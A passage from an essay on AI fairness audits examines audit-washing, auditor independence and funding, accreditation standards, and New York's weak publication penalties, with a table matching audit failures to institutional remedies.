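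ICLR Blogposts also argues that once a reputable firm has audited a system, the company gains a legal defence and regulators may stop looking. Mathematics could make this worse if readers take "satisfies Pareto optimality" to mean that experts have settled what is fair. A formula makes the contested choice easier to find, but only for people who read more than the headline result. An audit report could reduce the risk by stating beside the result who chose the axiom, who objected, and which proposed axioms nobody tested. The post suggests approving a system only for a particular context, with conditions that trigger a new audit, which would make a pass harder to advertise as a general certificate of fairness.

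### Which failures need something else?

Many of these failures have little to do with the wording of the criterion.

| Failure | Would a better criterion fix it? | What else would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor picks a measure after seeing the results | Mostly | Publishing the criterion before the test |
| The company sets its own benchmark | Partly | An independent body to write the criteria |
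| The employer decides that its tool is outside the law | Partly, by defining the object more clearly | Power for a regulator to inspect the tool |
| The auditor goes easy on a paying client | Slightly | Payment from a common fund; inspection of auditors |
| Managers choose what the auditor sees | No | A right of access; unannounced visits |
| The company hides an unfavourable audit | No | A public register; penalties |
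| The company ignores the findings | No | Deadlines and penalties |
| The system has a harmful purpose | Only if the criterion names the right outcome | A say for the people affected |

Car emissions tests show why auditor independence has to be addressed separately from formal criteria. The tests use numerical limits, which are about as formal as audit criteria can be. Yet Raji and colleagues cite research which found that private testing stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. Drivers also tended not to return to stations that failed their cars. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the company they were auditing.

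AI auditors face similar pressures. Lam and colleagues warn that New York's auditors have an incentive to do only the minimum that the independence rules require, and that a superficial appearance of rigour can contribute to audit-washing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in developers' published documents about their models. The developers had run 68% of these themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received money from companies whose models they helped evaluate. Under the White House accord, too, each company hires its own auditor.

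Outside AI, companies commonly pay their own auditors, but with safeguards. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, including those for organic food, medical devices and nursing homes, and found that wherever the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor first. Some AI auditors can now be assessed against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, but according to Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard* (2025), it applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems are a company's arrangements for governing its AI, so an auditor could be accredited without knowing how to test a reward model for an axiom.

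All 13 schemes gave auditors some access to confidential information, but the company may still control what they see. One analysis of PwC's factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's auditors had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Similarly, a provider being audited against an axiom could hand over only the preference records on which its system did well.

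Publication rules need penalties strong enough to enforce them. New York has no central register of audits, so nobody can tell when one is missing. A register could require employers to enter each audit before the auditor calculates ratios, which would make bad audits much harder to drop. Employers might still have a financial reason not to publish. As *Null Compliance* points out, the fine for a violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help somebody win a much larger discrimination case. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish, so an employer with a bad result may reasonably expect to save money by keeping it secret.
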